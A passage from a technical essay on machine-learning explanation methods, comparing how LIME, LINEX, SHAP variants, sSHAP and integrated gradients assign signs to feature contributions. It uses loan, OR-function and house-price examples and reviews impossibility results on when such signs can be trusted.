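| | LINEX | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.002 | 0.780 |
| CIFAR10 images, generated | MeLIME | 0.100 | 0.412 | 0.014 | 0.546 |
| | LINEX | 0.090 | 0.279 | 0.006 | 0.679 |
| Film reviews, generated | MeLIME | 0.029 | 0.391 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
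| | LINEX | 0.053 | 0.361 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

Across all the measures, LINEX was significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 40 cases and worse in 5. Its signs were clearly more consistent for the flowers and the CIFAR10 images. Part of the flower result came from averaging, since Smoothed LIME alone accounted for over a third of the difference. The flower test also used only ten variants per flower, while LIME's default is 5,000, so part of what LINEX removed may have been noise that LIME would not normally have.

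The high unidirectionality scores for the medical survey probably count a feature that is missing from every explanation as agreement, so they mean less than they seem to. The survey has 32 features, and each explanation could contain at most five. If a missing feature counted as having no sign, as the formula implies, the score could not exceed 5/32, or about 0.16.

LINEX had lower infidelity than LIME on all five datasets with random neighbours. MAPLE had lower infidelity than LINEX on the medical survey, as did MeLIME on the film reviews and, by a wide margin, on the fashion images. SHAP's infidelity was close to zero on every dataset, which follows from additivity. But its explanations transferred badly to neighbouring images, with a generalised infidelity of 1.962 for the fashion images and 1.376 for CIFAR10.

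Dhurandhar and colleagues suspect that MeLIME overfits the fashion images, because its lead almost disappears when the explanation for one image is used to predict the model's output for a neighbouring image. They also blanked out the pixels with the largest coefficients, and the predictions changed more with LINEX's pixels than with MeLIME's. The blanking test is better evidence than the consistency scores because it involves querying the model.

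Images near the border between two classes were an exception. In six examples, blanking the top 15% of MeLIME's pixels changed the predicted class, for instance from sneaker to sandal, while blanking LINEX's top pixels never did. Dhurandhar and colleagues call such cases rare, but a loan applicant just below the threshold is also near a border, and she has the most to gain from knowing which small change would get her accepted.

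### Signs that come from outside the model

Dhurandhar and colleagues also used LINEX on a financial institution's model for detecting fraudulent invoices. Experts thought the contributions, and especially their signs, made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices. For example, a low score on a country perception index implies a high risk of fraud, and LINEX usually gave this index a negative coefficient, while LIME often gave it a positive one. Agreement with what the experts knew about fraud is only indirect evidence about the model, which might have learned incorrect relationships.

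The distinction matters for methods that change an explanation because it looks wrong. Ito, Ochiai and Fukazawa (2020), of the Japanese phone company NTT Docomo, describe one such method in *健診データからの健康リスク予測技術の開発* ("Developing technology to predict health risks from check-up data"). They trained 33 models to predict whether 11 check-up results would be at dangerous levels one, two and three years ahead. For one employee, LIME gave eating quickly a contribution of −0.08 to the risk of a high body mass index after two years, and +0.03 after three. They found this hard to believe and attributed it to neighbours with sudden changes in weight.

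Their modified LIME, C-LIME, compares the slope of the line from the explained input to each neighbour with the model's derivative at the explained input. If the signs differ, C-LIME discards the neighbour as an outlier. It then fits the linear model to the remaining neighbours as usual, without constraining the coefficients. Knab and colleagues likewise list it as a change to sample generation only.

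Opposite slopes can lead LINEX to drop the feature, whereas C-LIME drops the neighbours that disagree and may keep the feature. If the effect really changes direction nearby, the explanation will hide this. In the employee's case, eating quickly disappeared from the top contributions for all three years. But each year's prediction comes from a separate model, and the models need not agree. If the two-year model had learned that eating quickly lowers the risk, LIME's minus sign was correct and pointed to a fault in that model. Changing that one answer and querying both models would show whether the two-year model had learned this.

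Restricting the coefficient itself is a more direct way to control its sign. Suppose a lender requires LIME's coefficient for income to be zero or more, because higher earners ought to be safer borrowers. If the features vary independently, this leaves a positive coefficient unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If an error in the training data has made the model penalise higher income, the explanation will leave income out, and both the applicant and the lender will miss the fault.

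Prior beliefs can have a similar but weaker effect. *BayLIME* (2020), which aims to make LIME's results consistent across repeated runs, replaces LIME's regression with a Bayesian one that lets users include prior knowledge about the coefficients. In the simplest case, the result is a weighted average of the prior coefficient and the coefficient estimated from the variants. If the prior is +0.10 with a weight of a quarter, and the variants give −0.02, the result is +0.01. Here the prior has changed the sign from negative to positive, but its weight would shrink with more variants, and the result would eventually become negative again.

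Even a constraint that doesn't mention signs can determine one. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) require a linear explanation to reproduce the model's output at the input exactly, which LIME doesn't do, and to use at most $k$ features:

$$w\cdot x=f(x),\qquad \|w\|_0\le k$$

They code each feature as +1 or −1, and the contribution of feature $i$ is $w_ix_i$. In their example, a model sets a loan's interest rate at 8%, with a low debt ratio contributing −3 percentage points and a short credit history +11. Either contribution can be negative as long as the two sum to +8, but with only one feature, its contribution has to be +8 even if the feature lowers the rate.

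A lender who wants income to count in an applicant's favour would do better to impose that condition on the model during training. The plus sign on income would then describe what the model does, and LIME could fit its coefficients without restricting their signs.

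## The case for averaging over many combinations of features

All the tests so far check what a model does when somebody changes a feature. A defender of SHAP can reply that its formula is meant instead to divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, begin with a passenger on the Titanic. The overall chance of survival was 32%, but their model gives this passenger 67%. Being female accounts for the increase, while travelling third class and, slightly, being an adult count against her. Nobody is going to change her sex or her ticket, but a reader still wants to know why her chances were better than a typical passenger's, and the effect of changing one feature alone isn't enough to explain that.

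Lundberg and Lee describe SHAP in the same way, as a route from the average prediction to the present one. The loan case shows what a plus sign means on this view. Ordinary SHAP with the unrelated background is the average of four comparisons, one with each possible applicant. Each comparison divides the difference between this applicant's probability of 0.60 and the other applicant's probability:

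| Compared with an applicant who has | Probability of that applicant | Home | Guarantor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A guarantor only | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| A home only | 0.90 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Neither | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Average | 0.65 | +0.025 | −0.075 | −0.05 |

The home's contribution is positive only because this applicant is compared with applicants who have neither feature. When the two features are added one at a time, the home adds 0.50 to the probability if it comes first and subtracts 0.10 if it comes second, which averages to +0.20. The home therefore accounts for a positive share of the difference from the average, even though losing it would raise this applicant's probability.

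This defence is right about the formula, but researchers have not always described the sign so carefully. Štrumbelj and Kononenko write that a feature value with a positive sign "contributes towards increasing the model's output". An applicant who read that beside "owns a home" would be unlikely to take it as a statement about people with neither a home nor a guarantor.

### What removing one feature misses

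Averaging over combinations replaced a simpler method. In 2008 Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko measured a feature's contribution by removing that feature alone, and Lemaire and colleagues published a similar method in the same year. As Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe them, both methods compare the prediction with its average when one feature varies and the others stay fixed:

$$r_i = f(x)-\sum_v p(v)\,f(x_{i\to v})$$

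where $p(v)$ is the weight of the value $v$ in the average.

$r_i$ is positive exactly when the feature's present value gives a higher output than its alternatives do on average. This is the condition in the weak version of the direction test that Rago and colleagues proposed much later. Yes-or-no features have only one alternative, so the older method always gets the sign of a nonzero contribution right for them. In the loan case, the contributions are 0.60 − 0.65 = −0.05 for the home and 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15 for the guarantor.

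The older method hides one input at a time, so it can miss the contributions of redundant inputs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of "1 OR 1", where the result is 1 if at least one input is 1. Hiding either input leaves the result at 1, so the method gives both a contribution of zero, even though only these inputs could have made the result 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko call this explanation incorrect.

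The lender's prediction has the same form. The software predicts repayment for anyone with a home, a guarantor or both, so an applicant with both could lose either one without changing the prediction. Neither passes the direction test as a reason for the prediction, and a DARX of it would be empty. An empty explanation is a poor answer to an applicant who asks why the software predicts that she will repay.

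Redundancy is probably common in real data. In one of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's examples, a random forest classified an animal as a bird because it had two legs and feathers and lacked teeth and hair. These features all point to the same class, so the forest might well have made the same prediction if any one of them had been different.

### How the all-subsets method handles the OR case

Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja (2009), in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*, responded by retraining the classifier on every subset of the features, so the method needed the learning algorithm and its training data. A year later, Štrumbelj and Kononenko kept the original classifier and averaged over the possible values of the missing features, treating all values as equally likely. They proved that these contributions are Shapley values. A textbook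 chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, credits them with introducing Shapley values for explaining single predictions.

Their procedure has three steps, which are easy to follow for "1 OR 1":

1. For each subset of the inputs, find how much the expected output rises when one learns their values. With nothing known, the expected output is 3/4, because three of the four possible inputs give 1. Knowing either input, or both, makes it 1. The rise is 1/4 in every case.
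2. Separate what each input adds by itself from what the pair adds. Each input adds 1/4 by itself. The two together also add only 1/4, so the pair has an interaction of 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4. The negative number measures their overlap.
3. Divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved. Each input gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

The two contributions of 0.125 sum to 0.25, the difference between the output and its average.

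Interventional SHAP includes the older measure, $r_i$, in its average. It is the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ comes last, which happens in one out of every $d$ orders. It therefore makes up half of the average with two features and a twentieth with 20. The rest comes from situations in which at least one other feature is also unknown. The more features a model has, the less weight SHAP gives to what happens when only one of them varies.

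The sampling method that Štrumbelj and Kononenko designed for larger models draws a random order of the features and a random background input. It then builds two inputs in which the features before $i$ have the values being explained and those after $i$ have background values. Feature $i$ has the value being explained in one input and the background value in the other, and its contribution is the average difference between the two predictions over many samples. Each sample measures the effect of changing one feature alone, but usually in an input that mixes values from the case being explained with values from another case. The averaging also takes a lot of computation. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated that, in the worst case, a feature needs about 65,000 samples for a 99% chance of an error below 0.01.

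### Additivity and the relevance test can conflict

SHAP's nonzero contributions for the OR case fail the relevance test because changing either input alone leaves the output at 1. No additive method can avoid this failure, which follows from the definitions of additivity and relevance alone. The derivation is not in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's paper.

1. The output for the input (1, 1) is 1, and its average over the four possible inputs is 3/4. Additivity therefore requires $\phi_1+\phi_2=1/4$.
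2. The output is also 1 for (0, 1) and for (1, 0). Neither feature can pass the relevance test, so an explanation that satisfies the test must have $\phi_1=\phi_2=0$.
3. These contributions sum to 0 instead of 1/4. No method can therefore satisfy both requirements for every model and input.

The same conflict arises with the stricter direction test for any background that includes the input (0, 0), since the average output is then below 1. If (0, 0) never occurs, the average is 1 and there is no difference to divide.

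Additivity can also conflict with the direction test when both features matter. If the baseline is somebody with neither a home nor a guarantor, the contributions for the applicant with both must sum to +0.20, so at least one must be positive. But under the direction test, her contributions can only be negative.

Choosing additivity has a cost that the OR case by itself does not reveal. Compare it with a model that simply adds up its two inputs:

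$$g(x_1,x_2)=0.50+0.25\,x_1+0.25\,x_2$$

This model also outputs 1 for the input (1, 1) and averages 0.75, and SHAP again gives each feature +0.125. But changing either feature from 1 to 0 lowers this model's output by 0.25, while the same change has no effect on the OR model. A reader therefore can't tell from the SHAP contributions whether the features are redundant.

She could learn this from the interactions in the second step, which are +1/4, +1/4 and −1/4 for the OR case, and +1/8, +1/8 and 0 for the additive model. In the OR case, the terms that involve the first feature add up to 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, which correctly shows that removing this feature alone makes no difference. The drawback is that the number of terms doubles with every added feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko hoped to highlight the most important interactions in later work.

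A reader who isn't shown the interactions may try to predict the effect of a change by subtracting a contribution. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a doctor whose software recommends 4 units of insulin and attributes 1, 1 and 2 units to three test results. The doctor expects the software to recommend about 2 units for a patient without the third result, but it recommends 3 and attributes 1.5 to each of the other two.

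Zhang and colleagues proved that a method restricted to simple explanations cannot always keep one explanation for every input and also match the model's output exactly. This conflict differs from the one above, which can arise with a single input. In the OR case, the best additive formula for all four inputs starts from 0.75 and adds or subtracts 0.25 for each feature. For the input (1, 1) it predicts 1.25, which is too high to be a probability. Adding a product of the two features corrects the formula. They therefore allow such products and accept some error to get an explanation that holds more widely. On film reviews and images, their methods had errors up to 31.8 times smaller than those of the alternatives.

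### Comparing with one similar case

Another way to make a contribution easier to interpret is to show what it compares the input with. Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, replace SHAP's background with a single reference case that resembles the input. They developed these Pairwise Shapley Values at the property company Zillow, and the idea follows the way people value a home by looking at recent sales of similar homes. For the input $x$ and the reference $x'$, the value function is

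$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

so every missing feature takes its value from the reference. The rest of the Shapley calculation stays the same.

A test of the method used a random forest that predicts house prices in King County, Washington. For a home of 1,360 square feet, interventional SHAP gave size a contribution of −\$97,000 and conditional SHAP gave it −\$316,000, but neither showed what size the home was being compared with. The pairwise explanation compared the home with a similar one. Being 430 square feet smaller took \$27,000 off the predicted price, and having traffic noise two units lower added \$38,000.

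A plus sign now means that the feature makes a positive contribution to the difference from this one reference. A feature with the same value in both cases always gets zero. If only one feature differs, it gets the whole difference, so its sign is correct for that change. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this by changing only the floor area of 500 homes, though additivity already guarantees it.

The first four rows in the table of loan comparisons are pairwise explanations. The references that differ from the applicant in one feature give correct signs, −0.10 for the home and −0.30 for the guarantor. The reference with neither the home nor the guarantor gives the home +0.20, which fails the direction test. In the OR case, a reference of (0, 0) gives each feature +0.50, so both fail the relevance test by a wider margin than with ordinary SHAP. A single reference helps only if it differs from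 the input in few enough features.

When a feature has more than two possible values, even a reference that differs only in that feature covers just one alternative. The applicant with a temporary contract gets a plus sign for her employment when the reference has no contract, and a minus sign when the reference has a permanent one. Both signs fail the full direction test, but each is correct for its own comparison, and a reader who can see the reference has no reason to apply the sign to the other case.

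Xu and colleagues checked directions on the house prices using three features with an obvious expected effect. Floor area and building grade should raise the price, and traffic noise should lower it. For each pair of homes, they divided the feature's contribution by the difference in that feature and checked the sign. For ordinary SHAP, which explains each home separately, they used the difference between the two homes' contributions. The pairwise methods matched the expected direction most often for all three features, even with randomly chosen references.

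This is only indirect evidence about the model, as is the fraud experts' approval of LINEX's signs. The measure also counts a pair as a match if both homes have the same value and the contribution is zero, and pairwise explanations give a zero contribution in that case by definition.

The check is more useful for finding faults in the model. If an exact pairwise contribution has an unexpected sign, changing that feature alone moved the predicted price in the unexpected direction for at least one combination of the two homes' other features.

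Xu and colleagues also found that agreement with the expected directions generally rose as the references became more similar to the homes. This fits the loan case, although similar homes may differ by smaller amounts as well as in fewer features. An unusual home may have no close match, which makes its explanation less reliable. Where a good match exists, the method is fast, taking 0.08 seconds per explanation compared with 1.83 seconds for interventional SHAP using 100 background cases.

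### Choosing the background for a purpose

A rejected loan applicant learns little from being compared with other rejected applicants. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long, Dervovic and Magazzeni, 2022) introduced Counterfactual SHAP, which uses a background of counterfactual inputs, or altered versions of the input that get a different outcome. Each contribution then measures a feature's share of the difference between the applicant and cases that would be approved.

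Suppose an applicant has neither a home nor a guarantor, and her probability of repayment is 0.40. Getting a home would raise it to 0.90, and getting a guarantor instead would raise it to 0.70. Either change would be enough for the software to predict repayment. If the background consists of these two counterfactuals in equal numbers, SHAP correctly gives negative contributions to both her lack of a home (−0.25) and her lack of a guarantor (−0.15).

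This works because each counterfactual differs from her in only one feature. When these counterfactuals are the background, every contribution averages the effects of single changes, so the effects of other combinations can't enter it. Any nonzero contribution from a yes-or-no feature therefore has the right sign, but mixed effects are still possible for features with more values.

The guarantee no longer holds when reaching the other outcome requires changing two features at once. For the applicant with both a home and a guarantor, the only counterfactual is an applicant with neither, so the home again gets +0.20. In the OR case, the only counterfactual for (1, 1) is (0, 0), and each feature gets +0.50. A counterfactual background does not help with redundant features because, by definition, changing only one of them does not alter the outcome.

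Text is difficult because a replacement word has its own effect on the prediction. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, examined a language model that classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. The model gave one of the background texts, "practice is fun but brief", a 0.51 probability of being negative. Replacing "practice" with "plot" lowered that probability to 0.03. This comparison therefore counts "plot" heavily against the negative classification, although Lu's own analysis ranked "plot" as the second most important word in favour of that classification.

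Lu regards this as a bias and argues for replacements that carry no information about the class, so that $p(y\mid x_i')=p(y)$. Lu approximates this by reweighting the samples according to the model's uncertainty. But if a contribution is only a share of the difference from a baseline, the comparison is correct, because "plot" does make that sentence less negative than "practice" does. The result is a problem only for a reader who wants to know what "plot" does in the original review.

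There may also be no neutral replacement for a feature. In the OR case, the output is 1 with a probability of 0.75 overall, but this probability rises to 1 if the first feature is 1 and falls to 0.50 if it is 0, so neither value is neutral. Even where a neutral word exists, SHAP averages over combinations with other words, so both the relevance test and the direction test can fail.

### Scoring features by whether they secure the outcome

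Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep Shapley's formula but change what it divides. They illustrate the problem with a small regression tree that has two yes-or-no features. Its outputs, worked out from the averages they report, are

$$f(1,1)=1,\quad f(1,0)=1,\quad f(0,1)=1.5,\quad f(0,0)=-0.5$$

For the input (1, 1), ordinary SHAP assigns 0 to the first feature and +0.25 to the second. But changing the first feature raises the output by 0.5, while changing the second alone has no effect.

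Their main replacement for the value function checks whether a set of features is enough to secure the outcome:

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the same outcome}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For a numerical output, "the same outcome" means a value within a chosen tolerance. In the tree, with a tolerance below 0.5, fixing the first feature is enough and fixing the second is not. The first feature gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0.

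Létoffé and colleagues call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the outcome. A set is minimal if dropping any feature from it would remove the guarantee. They proved that the new scores are zero for exactly the irrelevant features. In the financial classifier with every feature at +, the negative news cycle ($n$) guarantees the predicted event by itself, so it scores 1. The currency devaluation ($d$) and the housing market ($h$), which had received misleading credit, score 0.

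The share price trend ($s$) also gets zero, although changing it raises the probability of the event from 0.60 to 1. This is because these scores depend only on the predicted outcome, which is the same either way. If the output is instead the probability, with a tolerance of 0.1, both $s$ and $n$ are necessary to keep it near 0.60, and each gets +0.50.

But $s$ lowers the probability of the event, so its positive score doesn't show the direction of its effect. Létoffé and colleagues proved that these scores are never negative. A positive score means only that the feature helps keep the output where it is, whether that is high or low. The scores always sum to 1, so they don't account for the difference between the prediction and the average either. Anyone who read them as ordinary SHAP contributions would misunderstand both their signs and sizes.

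Changing one feature at a time can also miss relevant features. In the OR case, either feature secures the output by itself, so each forms a minimal set and gets a score of +0.50. Both are relevant by Létoffé and colleagues' definition, although changing either alone has no effect. However, a feature that can change the output by itself belongs to every set that secures the output, so it is always relevant and always gets a positive score.

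Exact scores are hard to compute, even with some types of classifier for which ordinary SHAP is fast. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also offer a practical version, sSHAP, which runs the usual SHAP software on a modified model that returns 1 if an input gets the same outcome as the one being explained, and 0 otherwise. They compared SHAP and sSHAP on six small decision trees that earlier work had used to show SHAP's faults. Across 112 inputs, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and sSHAP never did.

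The six trees were chosen for their faults, so they provide little evidence of how often the problem occurs elsewhere. sSHAP also does not guarantee a score of zero for irrelevant features. For the financial classifier with a uniform background, exact calculation with sSHAP's value function gives +0.42 to $n$, −0.08 to $h$ and +0.04 to $d$. The ranking is right, with $n$ well ahead, but the plus sign on $d$ is still misleading.

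## When a sign can be trusted and when no method can guarantee it

In the toy classifier, SHAP gives the currency devaluation ($d$) a misleading plus sign, but it could not have given $d$ a minus sign. Switching $d$ from − to + never lowers the probability of the event, whatever the other features are, and interventional SHAP cannot give such a feature a negative contribution.

The general condition compares the feature's present value $x_i$ with every value $b$ that it takes in the background. If

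$$f(x_i,z)\ge f(b,z)\quad\text{for every } b \text{ and all values } z \text{ of the other features,}$$

then $\phi_i\ge 0$. The proof has two steps:

1. Take any set $S$ of known features that does not include $i$, and let $R$ be the other unknown features. Interventional SHAP fills the gaps from the same background cases before and after it learns feature $i$, so

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)-f(x_S,X_i,X_R)\bigr]$$

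The two predictions in the bracket differ only in feature $i$. By the condition, no such difference is negative, so their average isn't either.

2. The contribution $\phi_i$ is a weighted average of these changes, and all the weights are positive. It therefore cannot be negative.

The same argument rules out a positive contribution when the inequality is reversed. Its second step holds for Shapley values in general. As *Explaining Risks* (2025), a paper on financial models, states it, a player's Shapley value is at least zero if adding that player never lowers the value of any group. LIME has similar protection for yes-or-no features if it varies them independently. Each coefficient then approaches a weighted average of the feature's effects as the sample grows, so only sampling noise can reverse the sign.

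Two common kinds of model meet the condition when their features are yes-or-no. An additive model is a sum of functions of one feature each, so having a home changes its output by the same amount for everyone. A logistic regression is additive only in the log-odds, but a feature with a positive weight still always raises the probability, though not by the same amount for everyone. Suppose the log-odds of repayment are −1, plus 2 for a home and 1 for a guarantor:

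| | Guarantor | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Does not own a home | 0.50 | 0.27 |

With all four cases equally common in the background, an applicant who has both a home and a guarantor gets contributions of +0.201 for the home and +0.085 for the guarantor. Losing either would lower her probability, so both signs pass the direction test. The original loan table does not meet the condition, because owning a home raises the probability for some applicants and lowers it for others.

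For a feature with many values, the condition often does not guarantee either sign. For example, if the predicted probability rises with income, the condition guarantees a plus sign only for an applicant who earns at least as much as everyone in the background data.

The condition rules out reversed signs, but SHAP can still credit a feature that has no effect at the input being explained. All four features of the toy classifier meet the condition in one direction or the other, so SHAP never reverses a sign for any of the sixteen inputs. But it gives such credit to $d$ and the housing market ($h$) when every feature is at +. Ruling this out as well requires that the feature change the prediction in every combination, as a feature with a nonzero weight does in a logistic regression.

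Conditional SHAP doesn't guarantee that a contribution's sign matches the feature's effect on the model's output, because the contribution also reflects what the feature implies about other features. Suppose a model starts from 0.50, adds 0.10 for owning a home and subtracts 0.30 for having a mortgage, and half of past applicants had both while the rest had neither. For an applicant with both, interventional SHAP gives +0.05 to the home and −0.15 to the mortgage. Conditional SHAP gives −0.05 to each, even though owning a home always raises this model's output.

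There is a catch. Anyone who knows that a yes-or-no feature meets the condition already knows which sign to expect.

### Models built to be monotonic

A lender can ensure the condition in advance by training a monotonic model, whose output never falls as a chosen feature rises. In *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, Chen (2023) examined whether explanations preserve this property. In Chen's credit example, one more overdue payment should never lower the predicted probability of default.

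Chen studied methods that compare the input with a single baseline case. If the feature is at or above its baseline value, its contribution should not be negative. Shapley values with one baseline meet this requirement, and so do integrated gradients, which add up the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt$$

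Neither factor can be negative here, so the product can't be either.

Integrated gradients fail a stronger requirement, that a feature's contribution should never shrink when the feature rises further. Chen's counterexample is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$ with a baseline of zero. With $x_2=1$, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 3 increases the output from 0.50 to 0.75. The Shapley contribution of $x_1$ grows from 0.25 to 0.375, but its integrated gradient falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. Both integrated gradients still have the right sign, and only a reader who compared them would wrongly conclude that raising $x_1$ had lowered the output. Chen suggests avoiding this by using the earlier input as the baseline for the later one.

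*Shapley in Context* (2026) applies the same guarantee to the sentiment of financial statements. If a word such as "strong" contributes positively in every context, its Shapley value must be positive. This premise is harder to ensure for a language model than for a credit model, because "strong" may well raise the score in "strong sales" but lower it in "strong headwinds".

### Reading changes from a SHAP plot

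Under a different condition, several SHAP explanations together can show the effect of a change. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever provides an explanation should also state which conclusions it supports. In its example, a doctor uses software that predicts heart disease, and age contributes −0.22 to the prediction for a patient aged 43. A SHAP dependence plot, which shows age's contribution against age for many patients, rises to zero at 53. The doctor may conclude that the software would predict a higher risk if this patient were ten years older.

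That conclusion is safe if the model is additive. The contribution of a feature then depends only on that feature, and the difference between two points in the plot is exactly the change in the prediction:

$$f(x_{i\to v})-f(x)=\phi_i(v)-\phi_i(x_i)$$

The applicant with a temporary contract benefits from seeing the contributions for all three employment types. Her model uses only employment, so it is additive, and the contributions are +0.29 for a permanent contract, +0.03 for a temporary one and −0.32 for none. By comparing them, she can see that a permanent contract would raise her prediction and having no contract would lower it, which she could not tell from the plus sign on her own contribution.

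Additivity of the model is a separate condition from monotonicity. The logistic regression above is monotonic, but its probabilities are not additive. A model that adds a hump-shaped effect of age to an effect of income is additive but not monotonic. (Additivity of the contributions, by contrast, holds for SHAP with any model.)

If the model isn't additive, changing a patient's age also changes the contributions of other features, and the plot for age doesn't show this. In one case from Günther and colleagues, the contribution of age rises with age among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours, yet raising this patient's age lowers the prediction. Among the neighbours who have chest pain during exercise, the contribution of that feature varies between 0.3 and 0.5, so it must depend on other features, possibly including age.

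To measure the departure from additivity, they take a region $U$ around the patient and calculate how much each contribution varies among people with the same value of its own feature:

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim U}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\phi_j(X)\mid X_j\bigr)\bigr]\le\varepsilon$$

If this holds for all $d$ features, an additive model can approximate $f$ in the region with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. The error is a sum of $d$ leftover terms, each with a mean square of at most $\varepsilon$, and the mean square of a sum of $d$ terms is at most $d^2$ times the largest mean square among them.

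The original loan table reaches this limit exactly. Among homeowners, the home's contribution is +0.025 with a guarantor and +0.175 without one, so the variance is 0.0056, and the other variances are the same. The limit is four times that variance, or 0.0225, so the typical error is 0.15. The best additive model gives a home an effect of +0.20 for every applicant, midway between its real effects of −0.10 and +0.50.

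The bound is harder to meet with more features. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.05 with 13 features requires each contribution to vary by no more than about 0.004 around its own curve. Even when the average error is small, the sign can be wrong in an individual case.

The explanation card therefore includes a direct check. For each point in the region, the provider varies the age, queries the model and records the change in the prediction. The card shows the largest and smallest changes as two lines around the curve. If the lines are far apart, the plot doesn't describe what the model does. If both lie above zero for a given change in age, that change raised the prediction in every case checked. This second conclusion depends only on the queries, not on SHAP values.

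### One contribution for opposite behaviours

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for someone who knows only that a model is a neural network, a single SHAP contribution may be no better than a guess about how the model responds to a change in that feature.

The four possible models of repayment below depend only on income and follow straight lines between the values shown. The applicant earns 30 thousand, and the background is a single case with an income of 50 thousand.

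| Income in thousands | 25 | 30 | 35 | 50 | Contribution at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Second model | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Third model | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Fourth model | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

A small raise helps the applicant under the first and third models and hurts her under the second and fourth. The contribution depends only on the difference between the model's predictions at 30 and 50 thousand, so it doesn't show whether the prediction rises or falls near her income.

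The theorem covers every method with two properties. One is additivity, which Bilodeau and colleagues call completeness. The other is linearity: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the contribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so do integrated gradients under mild conditions. Together the properties fix the contribution in any such model:

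$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

There are also two assumptions. The first is that the background includes values of the feature outside the range in question, here 25 to 35 thousand. The second is that the class of possible models allows any behaviour inside that range to be combined with straight lines outside it. Large enough networks of the common ReLU type meet the second assumption, because they can compute any function made of straight pieces.

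Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's problem as a hypothesis test. The reader wants to know whether the model rises or falls near the applicant's income and uses some rule to decide from the contribution alone. The rule's specificity is the chance that it correctly answers "rises", for whichever rising model gives it the most trouble. Its sensitivity is the corresponding chance for "falls". The theorem is

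$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

The proof follows the pattern of the table. For any two behaviours inside the range, tilting the lines outside it can give both models the same contribution. A rule that outputs "falls" with probability $h$ for that contribution then has a sensitivity of at most $h$ and a specificity of at most $1-h$, which random guessing can match.

A method that fails in the worst case could still work for most models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average over models of the form $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x=1$, the sign of the contribution disagrees with the slope for more than a quarter of these models. But this result depends on the background average of $x$ being zero, which they assume in their proof but don't state in the proposition. With $n=2$ and a background split evenly between 0.8 and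 −0.8, the signs disagree for 31% of models. If every background case is 0.8, they disagree for only about 2%, because a background close to the input makes the contribution much more like a slope.

The experiments used neural networks for five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks and explained 20 inputs. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and checked whether higher values gave a higher average output than lower ones. They then tried to predict the answer from the contribution, using 40 different thresholds. They also tried to find the features the output was most sensitive to, using only the size of the contribution.

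SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The first task favours methods that estimate slopes, including the version of LIME used here, which has no bins. SHAP doesn't estimate slopes, so its poor result is unsurprising, but it still matters for anyone who uses SHAP to decide which way to change a feature.

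People also misread contributions close to zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow in general.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to query the model about the question itself. Suppose one wants to know whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ ever changes the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output can't change faster than $L$ times the feature. Testing $n$ random values never raises a false alarm and finds a real effect with probability

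$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries detect an effect 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply if several features may change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance of detecting an effect requires about 20,000 queries.

The theorem does not cover querying the model or DARX, because both use more than the contribution. It does not cover the gradient either, because the gradient is not additive in the required sense. The gradient correctly describes small enough changes but may be wrong about larger ones. LIME also falls outside the theorem, but its signs may still be wrong. Conditional SHAP is not covered either, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it. A comparison with one reference case can fall outside the theorem if the reference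 lies inside the range in question, because the first assumption then fails.

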